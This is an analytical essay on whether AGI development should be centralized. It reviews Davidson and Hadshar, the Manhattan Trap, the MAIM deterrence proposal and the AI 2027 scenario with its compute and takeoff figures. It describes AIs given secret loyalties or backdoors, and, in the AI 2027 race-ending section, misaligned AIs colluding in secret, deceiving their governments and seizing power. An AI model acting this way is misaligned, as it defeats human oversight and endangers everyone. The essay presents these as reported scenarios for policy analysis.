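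The commenters looked for historical evidence and found little that was clear. The Manhattan Project is a poor test because hardly any Western group had money to build a bomb before it began, so there was little to centralize. Nuclear fusion may be a better one. In the 1960s many groups were trying different reactor designs and learning quickly. Then advocates of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government's fusion funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Other commenters replied that fusion lacked good enough magnets, materials and electronics, and that the field may have centralized because the problem was hard. Like fusion in the 1960s, and unlike the bomb in 1941, AI in 2024 already had many well-funded groups working on it.

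Another comment gave a more ordinary reason to expect a slowdown. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. The best-run of several companies will probably make these decisions better than a single project with no competitor to compare it with. But a single project that noticed a warning sign could stop to investigate without falling behind a domestic rival.

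### Power and coups

Davidson and Hadshar were more confident that centralizing would concentrate power. Competing companies sell their AI cheaply and soon because a rival will if they don't. A single project could keep its strongest systems for itself and sell weaker ones at a high price, which would leave everyone else much less able to act. It would also be closer to the government, because the White House can involve itself more deeply in one project than in five.

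Their greatest fear was a coup. A single project would have no rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing, so its leaders could more easily give its AIs secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases or back doors that serve the developers or a small group. The authors admitted that competition can also lead to secret loyalties, since a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal them.

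The government could limit the danger by letting many companies adapt and resell the project's models, forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media, and letting outsiders see the project's capabilities and risk analyses. Davidson and Hadshar doubted that such limits would last. Competition forces a company to sell widely to survive, but a government project would do so only because of a policy, which the people who made it could reverse. They had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become enormously powerful.

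*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which they wrote with Lukas Finnveden, develops this worry. Anyone who tries to seize a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. The report argues that leaders could replace those people with AIs loyal only to them, or that developers could build secret loyalties into AIs. A few insiders could also keep superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to themselves. The report recommends auditing AIs for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which they can do only while more than one exists.

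This bears on Aschenbrenner's trust in courts, laws and military norms, which work because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders. If AIs do those jobs, they will refuse such orders only if someone builds them to, and in a single project that decision would belong to the same people whose orders the AIs might refuse.

The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects humans to lose control of AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others in the field, and they had not modeled the tradeoff between misalignment and concentration of power. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent could accept everything they wrote about power and still want whatever number of projects made misalignment least likely.

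### One target or several

A single project has only one security system that can fail, and it gets the government's best protection. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that it would be harder to steal from. They doubted that the weights would be safer overall, because China would try harder to steal them and might start earlier, before the defenses were ready. A crash program might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. In an example from the comments, three companies with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000, any of whom might be a spy.

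A commenter replied with some arithmetic. Suppose spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three projects they must divide their efforts, so their chance falls to 33 percent at each. Their chance of at least one success is then

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70 percent.

For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of theft at each would have to be only about 21 percent. This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that the projects are about equally advanced. If one company is far ahead, a thief gains less by stealing from one that is behind. But Davidson and Hadshar want several projects of similar strength, to balance one another's power, and weak security at any one project does the most damage under that arrangement.

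The note replies that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project could be. It says the government probably could bring two to five companies up to the fourth level, and perhaps the fifth, of RAND's five-level scale for AI security. This is possible in principle, but the Harrises' findings suggest it would be expensive, since every extra site would need its own secure buildings and parts. The security argument for fewer projects seems stronger than the note allows, though it does not require reducing them to one.

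### More projects, more draws

The most developed reply to the note compares AGI development to drawing balls from an urn. Each AGI is a draw, and some of the balls are misaligned systems. One bad draw could be fatal even if all the others are good because, in the commenter's view, it is easier to destroy or extort humanity than to protect it. Fewer projects would mean fewer draws, even if nobody were racing. With the commenter's example risk of 5 percent per draw, and assuming the draws are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 5 percent with one project, 14 percent with three and 26 percent with six.

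Davidson answered that one good project might make the others safer. It could find an alignment method that works for very capable systems, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, which would persuade the other companies and the regulators. He compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40 percent chance of solving it. The five succeed only if aligned AIs can protect the world from misaligned ones, so five projects are better when the chance of that is above 40 percent. In 2025, AI 2027 and its critics disagreed about how likely such protection is.

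The commenter pointed out that a company with a solution would have to give valuable secrets to its competitors. Davidson thought the company might at least use its aligned AI to test other people's, and that customers would prefer a system they could trust. He expected the good project to matter more for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

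The exchange resumed in spring 2025, after several companies had released models that plainly lied to users. Many users kept using them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the hope that customers would push companies to make their models safe, though he didn't think a typical government project would do much better. He had also grown more worried about racing, and now thought that two projects were probably better than six, as well as probably better than one.

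### A single body for pre-training

Davidson and Hadshar also mention a compromise, which one of the comments describes in more detail. A single body would do all the pre-training in the West and test the models for catastrophic risks. The government would bar it from every other activity and watch it closely. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products, and compete to sell them. No Western rival could force the body to hurry, because only it could increase the scale of pre-training. And since it could not sell anything, it could not charge monopoly prices or use the profits to influence politics.

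This is full centralization by Davidson's definition, so the proposal depends on whether the ban holds. It lets the body train AIs that do AI research, because the body needs them for its own work, and Aschenbrenner expects such AIs to start the takeoff. The downstream companies would compete on products, but the body could still outgrow all of them if its research AIs improved much faster than the models it released. The comment says that someone would have to study whether the limits could be made robust.

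### Is a single project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner thought much of this debate was irrelevant because the government would take over in any case. Davidson and Hadshar thought centralization was plausible but not inevitable, and answered three arguments for it.

Training may become so expensive that only one project can afford it. According to the note, two projects could still split the revenue and cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. This assumes that competition doesn't reduce total revenue. One commenter observed that competition between similar models had already pushed prices down toward the cost of running them, so two projects might together earn much less than one would alone. Training costs could therefore leave fewer projects than the note suggests, though antitrust law discourages consolidation.

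The leader might also gain a decisive strategic advantage once AIs do its research. The authors took this danger very seriously but thought governments could prevent it by supervising the leader closely and requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Governments could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts both the chips and the gains from better algorithms.

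That last rule would cap the lead in capability, so the lead it allowed in months would shrink as research sped up. Training runs grow four- to fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute rises 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap amounts to 10 or 11 months. If AIs made algorithmic progress ten times faster, the same gap would amount to only about two months. The rule is one of the few proposals from this period aimed at the lead itself, but a government would have to adopt it before the leader became too powerful to regulate.

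Finally, the government will want to be involved for national security reasons. Davidson and Hadshar agreed, but pointed out that the government can hire several contractors or partner with several companies. The Commission's recommendation, which included contracts for many firms, would have involved the government in this way.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a different argument against the race. They granted its advocates two premises, that superintelligence will give the first state that has it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first. They argued that anyone who believes both should want to avoid the race.

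If China believes that an American project will soon be able to disable its nuclear forces, it has a reason to strike first, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited attack on data centers that it hopes will not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman found three conditions under which the United States could avoid this danger, but none supports the case for a single government project. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and the United States has nobody to beat. The project might stay secret, but one that large is very hard to hide. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race is close and the Americans have no time to spare for safety. Good security would stop China from keeping up by stealing the research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

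The premises also make losing control more dangerous, because the AI would be able to defeat every army. It could give one state that advantage only if it improved very fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene, but very fast improvement leaves the least time to find methods of control. A race meant to defend democracy could also end it, because whoever commands a system that can overwhelm China's military can presumably overwhelm Congress.

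This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts all its premises, but less well against the Commission, which mostly wanted to tip the balance of power and could reject the idea of a decisive advantage. The prediction of war is also open to doubt, because a state that puts survival first has strong reasons not to bomb a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman say only that a limited attack might seem the smaller risk.

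From these dangers they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by building superintelligence whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each side would rather hold back if the other does, and builds only out of fear that the other is building. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These are the payoffs their text describes; the table in the paper fits it only if the column player's number comes first.) Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

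10p > 2p + (1 − p), that is, if p > 1/9.

A government would need to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival would cooperate, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But that figure assumes that winning alone is worth little, and advocates of racing believe it is worth a great deal. If it were worth 9, the government would have to be more than 50 percent sure. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help.

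Another of the paper's examples shows how sure a frightened state might need to be that its rival won't build superintelligence. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. Inspections would change its mind only if they brought the Chinese risk below 10 percent, making the United States more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. Adding the dangers of war and dictatorship makes building less attractive and reduces the confidence required. If the total risk from building were 40 percent, 60 percent confidence would be enough.

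Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research the paper cites, argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman expected superintelligence to be easier to control than most weapons, since satellites can see the largest data centers and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Their assumption that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI is less convincing, because in 2024 the most likely developers of superintelligence were companies with commercial products, and the same data centers could serve both purposes. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to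 a moratorium.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agreed that China would not wait passively while the United States built superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They described a Manhattan Project as a desert compound that satellites could easily see and missiles could easily hit, with a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. They attributed the idea to the Commission, although their description fits Aschenbrenner's plan better than the contracts and priority ratings the Commission requested.

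Hendrycks and his co-authors relied on threats rather than the treaty that Katzke and Futerman hoped for. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under this proposal, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training data or weights so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centers, and as a last resort threaten other targets.

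The deterrent works only if projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and his two co-authors argued that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. They therefore considered MAIM a description of the existing situation as well as a proposal. The Harrises' evidence of cheap sabotage also suggests that projects are easy to damage.

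To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommended that governments make clear in advance which acts would provoke which responses, and that they put data centers far from cities. It also said states should agree not to fortify their projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses so that each side remained vulnerable. The threat of attack would then give each side a reason to admit inspectors, who could distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers. AIs might do some of the inspecting, since an AI could examine code and report only whether the project followed the rules. The paper predicted that the standoff would delay superintelligence, but said the standoff should not last for decades.

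If MAIM worked, at least two powers would remain, because rivals would target any project that came close to turning a country's modest lead into dominance. The proposal leaves open how many companies each power should have, and rivals would threaten a private company nearing superintelligence just as much as a government project.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race but doubts that it would stay stable. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, which the paper considers dangerous between nuclear powers. This is a strong objection, because every company and government wants protection against hackers for other reasons. If the security that Aschenbrenner and the Harrises recommend succeeded, it would leave rivals with only violent ways to deter a project.

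*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests that a regime of this kind may arise by default, cites as precedents US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and US cyberattacks on North Korea's. But Iran and North Korea were far weaker than their attackers, and Germany was already at war with the Allies. None of the cases shows that a great power would tolerate sabotage by an equal in peacetime. MAIM also requires both governments to recognize an approaching takeoff in time. A rival may see little sign of one if a project's AIs begin to speed up its research inside existing data centers.

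### Kokotajlo against secrecy

Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, published the post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025, the same month the scenario appeared. He thought that a leading company would by default use its strongest AIs internally and tell the public little about them. He argued that this would leave alignment to a small group of insiders working in a hurry, while most of the scientists who could find their mistakes would not know there was anything to check. He also argued that secrecy would let the few people in charge of the company, or of the government behind it, gain enormous power before anyone outside could object.

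In 2019 Kokotajlo explained how a project could keep its lead by hoarding discoveries. In 2025 he still expected a leader to do this, as the company in AI 2027 does, but he thought it would be wrong to. His position is compatible with part of Aschenbrenner's, because a company can tell the public what its AI can do and how the AI is tested without publishing the weights or training methods that a rival would want to steal. The Harrises say the Chinese state has almost certainly infiltrated the companies already, and complete secrecy about capabilities does little to stop a thief who is inside.

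## AI 2027: how several companies become one

In *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario Kokotajlo published that same month, the leading company, OpenBrain, does much of what he objected to. The story is told mostly month by month. OpenBrain keeps its best AIs to itself, DeepCent follows a few months behind, and the other American companies gradually stop mattering. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to write the scenario. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had run the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who knew about AI hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material so that people would want to read it.

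Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction, and hoped it would be wrong. According to its introduction, they wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The year 2027 was their single most likely date, not their median. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and his colleagues' medians ran into the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They considered the scenario much better grounded through the end of 2026, because that part mostly extends existing trends, but most of the consolidation happens later.

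### A leader among several

In late 2025 OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It is building the world's largest data centers and focusing on AIs that speed up AI research. By early 2026 these AIs make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster.

At first this isn't enough for OpenBrain to pull ahead of its rivals. Several of them release models that match or beat its public model of a few months earlier, and one of these models has freely downloadable weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model, Agent-1, and in late 2026 a version that is ten times cheaper. Until the end of that year the American companies are in an ordinary commercial race, in which each can study the others' releases and try to beat them.

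*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, contains the estimates behind its compute shares. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading company's share of that stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. He used OpenAI as an example, with its share of the world total rising from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent three years later.

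But Dean expected the two or three largest companies to reach 15 to 20 percent each. That would concentrate compute in a few American companies without giving any of them a commanding share, so one company would need an advantage other than chips to leave the others behind.

### China pools first

The first merger in the scenario happens in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. China's leader has always preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalize Chinese AI research.

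The companies start by sharing ideas, since they are busy finishing current work. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes that by the end of the year the companies are sharing weights and dividing tasks among their data centers. Within about a year the best researchers have joined a collective that DeepCent leads.

Moving chips takes longer than sharing ideas. A new high-security site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives more than 80 percent of China's new AI chips, and over 90 percent by the end of 2026. The older chips are mostly in use for other purposes, such as recommending content on social networks, or sit in small clusters around the country. Some companies have also placed large orders for their own purposes and don't want to give up all their compute. As a result, the Tianwan site has 40 percent of China's AI compute in February 2027 and 60 percent in August, when DeepCent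 uses another 15 percent elsewhere.

In the story, pooling adds no chips, but it lets China triple the share of the world's AI compute that it devotes to developing AGI, even as its overall share falls slightly. Dean estimated that in late 2024 China used about 14 percent of the world's AI compute and devoted a fifth of that to developing AGI, or roughly 3 percent of the world total. If DeepCent controls 75 percent of a national share of 12 percent, it has 9 percent of the world total, close to the 10 percent it has in the story.

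Davidson and Hadshar worried that an American merger would provoke a Chinese one. In AI 2027, China starts to merge its projects more than a year before the United States does, because it has fewer chips and needs to concentrate them. That reasoning is sound, but AI 2027 gives less explanation of why a leader who distrusts software companies would act in 2026, when the American companies are still publicly overtaking one another and nobody has built anything close to AGI.

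### Secrecy, a theft and a cautious president

Late in 2026, the US Defense Department begins contracting with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. The contract has a DX rating, the priority status that the Commission wanted for AI supplies. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this arrangement to make the scenario concrete and were not at all confident in it.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic research. This time the company does not release the model. It cites the dangers, but it also prefers using Agent-2 for research to selling it. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what the model can do, as do the Chinese spies inside the company. Rivals have no new OpenBrain product to learn from until July.

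OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government the next month, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Somebody raises nationalization, and a staff member drafts a memo with options from doing nothing to a full takeover. Advisers from the technology industry tell the president that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds some security requirements to the contract. OpenBrain has good reason to keep him informed, because he is the only person who could stop it. According to the notes, he might also help by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing its competitors.

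China then steals Agent-2, which shortens the American lead and convinces both governments that they are in an arms race. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because so much of China's compute is now at one isolated site.

The second-placed project is Chinese because of the theft. In February 2027 OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent, and the other American companies together have five times as much as DeepCent. By Dean's estimates, at least one of those companies should be larger than DeepCent on its own. But DeepCent, unlike them, has a copy of the leader's model. Without espionage, the runner-up would probably be another American company, and the scenario would look much less like a contest between two countries. Russia's spies also take ideas from American companies,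 but Russia gains little because it has no notable AGI project.

In May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Until then, its employees have lived with people from other AI companies and met them at parties, and many of its research secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Officials want to keep those secrets from China, but the lockdown also cuts American rivals off from ideas they could have picked up this way. Allied governments know very little until August, when the closest ones get limited access to a few copies of a newer model, and no coalition of democracies like Aschenbrenner's ever forms.

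### The rivals' failed appeal

In July the trailing American companies release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind, in the middle of the range where they started. The true gap may be smaller, since they may have better unreleased models. Their lag in months has not grown, but the gap in capability has grown a great deal because OpenBrain's progress multiplier has risen from 3 in January to 10 in June. Kokotajlo's review of his 2019 argument left this possibility open.

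OpenBrain's rivals see that they can no longer compete, and they ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. They are too late, because the president has already sided with OpenBrain. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. This cheaper version of its newest model is far better than anything its rivals sell.

The scenario gives this step only a couple of sentences, and it needed more. Together, the rivals have about half of the world's AI compute, and 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain while 25 percent approve. Rivals in that position would normally find allies in Congress or go to court. Kokotajlo and Lifland dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president. That may be right over a few weeks, but it is a judgment about American politics, and nothing in the research on compute or algorithms supports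 it.

By August, American companies together have 70 percent of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and DeepCent has 10 percent. OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. DeepCent is two months behind, meaning that it is roughly where OpenBrain was in June. With fewer chips and slower progress, it would need more than two months to reach OpenBrain's current level.

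Both governments now make emergency plans. If the American lead comes under threat, the White House could use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The Pentagon prepares to attack Chinese data centers as a last resort. Hawks in Beijing want to move against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China would also like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats are not interested.

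In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be misaligned. The White House is afraid of the AI and increasingly afraid of the company, so it expands its contract to create an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials. This gives the government a say in the leading project without a purchase or merger. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

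The table tracks the compute and the leads in both. "Research feedback" means AIs speeding up the research that produces better AIs, and "state fear" means a government's fear of a rival country or of the AI itself.

| Date | Event | Share of world AI compute | Behind OpenBrain | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain concentrates on automating research | – | US rivals 3–9 months | Research feedback |
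| Mid-2026 | China begins to pool researchers and chips | China 12% | DeepCent about 6 months | State fear, compute pooling |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute | – | Espionage |
| July 2027 | US rivals ask for regulation and fail | – | US rivals about 6 months | Research feedback, secrecy |
| August 2027 | Both governments make emergency plans | OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70%, DeepCent 10% | DeepCent 2 months | State fear |
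| November 2027, race ending | OpenBrain stays ahead without a merger | – | DeepCent 3 months | Research feedback |
| November–December 2027, slowdown ending | The president closes five trailing US projects | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% | DeepCent about level | State fear, compute pooling |

### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November OpenBrain has a still better model, Agent-5, and DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, but the US president refuses because he thinks he is winning.

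Nobody invokes the Defense Production Act, since the American lead isn't in danger. The other American companies drop out of the story. Presumably they still have about half of the world's AI compute, but AI 2027 never explains what they do with it. Perhaps Agent-5 is so much better that their chips no longer matter, but the companies could at least rent them out at a very high price.

OpenBrain now gains power without a merger. Officials, generals and members of Congress come to rely on its AI, Agent-5, which ends up with nearly complete control of the company's compute. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned. Their goals differ, but they secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each warns its own government that the other country is building terrible new weapons, and both countries spend 2028 arming.

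In 2029 the governments make peace. At the AIs' suggestion, they agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations but has the goals of the two AIs that designed it. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. Consensus-1 is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but it comes from a merger of two leading AIs, not from one project conquering the other. The humans on both sides approve the merger without understanding it.

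### The slowdown ending

If two members change their votes, the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain has spent October training a model less capable than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up.

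The government therefore seeks the trailing companies' chips. In November the president negotiates with the companies' leaders, who want to keep some power and don't trust OpenBrain's record on safety. They agree to what the scenario calls soft nationalization in return for places in the new project. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

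Aschenbrenner expected a merger before the takeoff, but in this ending it happens during the takeoff and makes a slowdown possible. The government closes OpenBrain's rivals only when OpenBrain is losing its lead, whereas the usual expectation is that a company's growing strength will prompt a government order. OpenBrain's strength does lead to the creation of the Oversight Committee.

The order raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent by giving it 30 of the 50 percentage points held by other American companies. The remaining 20 points stay where they are because the chips are in small clusters, do essential work or would be too hard to secure. At the 3.4-fold annual growth that Dean expected for a leading company, a 2.5-fold increase equals about nine months of growth. That is less than half of Epoch's estimate for a national project, which would also buy new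 chips, whereas the president in AI 2027 only moves existing ones between companies.

The merger does not restore the lead immediately. In December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability, although OpenBrain has five times the compute. By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. Some of that difference comes from American sabotage, which, together with the work of defending against it, slows DeepCent by 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February. The recovered lead therefore does not measure the effect of pooling alone.

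### How the order could fail

The merger depends on the chief executives' consent. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that if the executives resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In the story, the executives file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their companies' compute. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain.

At the $15,000 per H100-equivalent that Dean projected for 2027, replacing 30 percent of the world's stock of AI chips would cost more than $400 billion. A chief executive might give up that many chips for some control over superintelligence. The shareholders would get no such control, and they could sue even if the chief executive did not.

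The AI companies also don't own all the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon. Dean expected Amazon, Google and Microsoft each to own about 18 percent of the world's AI compute by 2027, and the leading AI company to own only about 6 percent. To reach 50 percent, that company would need the chips of at least three other owners. The president would therefore have to win over the cloud companies too, but the scenario mentions only the leaders of the AGI companies.

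Security is another difficulty. By December the American side has protections at the top two levels of RAND's security scale. The Harrises' doubts about refitting existing data centers apply here, because OpenBrain has just taken over five competitors' centers. Superhuman AIs might refit them faster than people could, but the scenario doesn't show how they would replace the vulnerable parts.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader thought it unlikely that the US government would pick one company as the winner and give it everyone's data centers, especially under the Trump administration. Kokotajlo replied that AI has strong returns to scale and that small companies would struggle against giant data centers and training runs. Returns to scale are a reason to expect few projects, but they don't make such a government order more likely, and several of the companies it would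 close are giants themselves. Kokotajlo also said the authors were not at all confident that states rather than companies would end up with the most control.

### Who is left in charge

After the merger the committee includes five to ten technology executives, among them the leaders of the closed projects, and five to ten officials, among them the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that defines the AIs' goals. Every member can read what the others ask the AIs, so nobody can secretly get their help in plotting against a colleague. Davidson and Hadshar doubted that one project could stay honest without outside rivals to expose it. In the slowdown ending, the rivals are inside the project and are supposed to watch each other. Some members think about seizing power but hold back because their allies or the AIs might betray them, and because it has become harder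 to hide a loyalty in an AI whose thoughts others can read.

The two-country race does not last in this ending either. AI 2027 lists only three ways it can end in its summary: war, a deal or effective surrender. By mid-2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, while DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. Without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 tells the White House everything. The two AIs design Consensus-1, as in the race ending, but this time it enforces a bargain that mostly favors the Americans. Around 2030 the AIs help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a US-controlled world government under the United Nations name.

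AI 2027 calls this the more hopeful ending but says it is not a recommendation. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that successful alignment would probably leave power with, at most, a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch. He thought they would be too divided to be crushing dictators, but that their rule could still fairly be called "technofeudalism".

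## Why the leader's advantage grows in AI 2027

DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and only two months behind in August 2027. Yet OpenBrain is harder to catch by then, because its AIs do most of its research and do it much faster than people could. AI 2027 explains how much faster, and why, in a supplement on takeoff speed.

### What the multiplier measures

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define the progress multiplier by comparing two hypothetical versions of the leading AGI project. Both have the same staff and chips, and neither may add much compute during the comparison. The first uses its AIs to speed up algorithmic research, while the second may not use any AI built after 2024 to do its researchers' work. If the second needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the first makes in one week, the progress multiplier is N.

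The multiplier covers all of research, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it is lower than you would expect from the speed and number of the AIs. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which thinks about 50 times as fast as a person and is better at AI research than any human. Together they give OpenBrain a multiplier of only about 50, because of the experiment bottleneck that Aschenbrenner also discussed.

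The multiplier also leaves out half of AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half to better algorithms and half to more compute, and in 2027 compute still grows at its usual rate. With a multiplier of 10, as in June 2027, overall progress therefore runs at

½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

times the normal rate, which they round to five.

A project with a high multiplier can still run out of discoveries quickly. Suppose the cost of training a model like GPT-4 has halved every year, and AIs then give the project a multiplier of 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after another five to ten years, the AIs run out after 18 to 37 days.

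Kokotajlo and Lifland use OpenBrain's staff and chips as the baseline for every company's multiplier. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier just by firing researchers whom its AIs had made redundant. The shared baseline makes OpenBrain's 25 and DeepCent's 10 comparable. But the 10 is the multiplier DeepCent's AIs would give a project with OpenBrain's resources. DeepCent has half as many chips, so its real pace must be lower.

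### From human years to calendar months

The forecast divides the takeoff into steps between four milestones. A superhuman coder can do the best human coder's work faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human's research taste, the judgment of which experiments to run and what their results imply. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at research than any human, and the last milestone is superintelligence itself. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of chips, then divide that time by the multiplier.

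| Milestone | Multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next | Forecast time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The multiplier rises during each step, so the division is not quite as simple as 19 ÷ 25. If it rises exponentially from a to b as the work proceeds, a step that would take humans H years takes

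H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

years. For the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 ≈ 0.3, the same as the median of their simulation. The three steps together would take humans more than a century, and the forecast compresses them into about a year.

The 19 years come from a rule for diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AIs by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and five more to build the superhuman researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They define the next leap as twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If they had guessed ten years for the earlier leap instead of five,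 the same rule would have given 60. Their 80 percent interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and their interval for the final leap runs from 2.4 to a million years.

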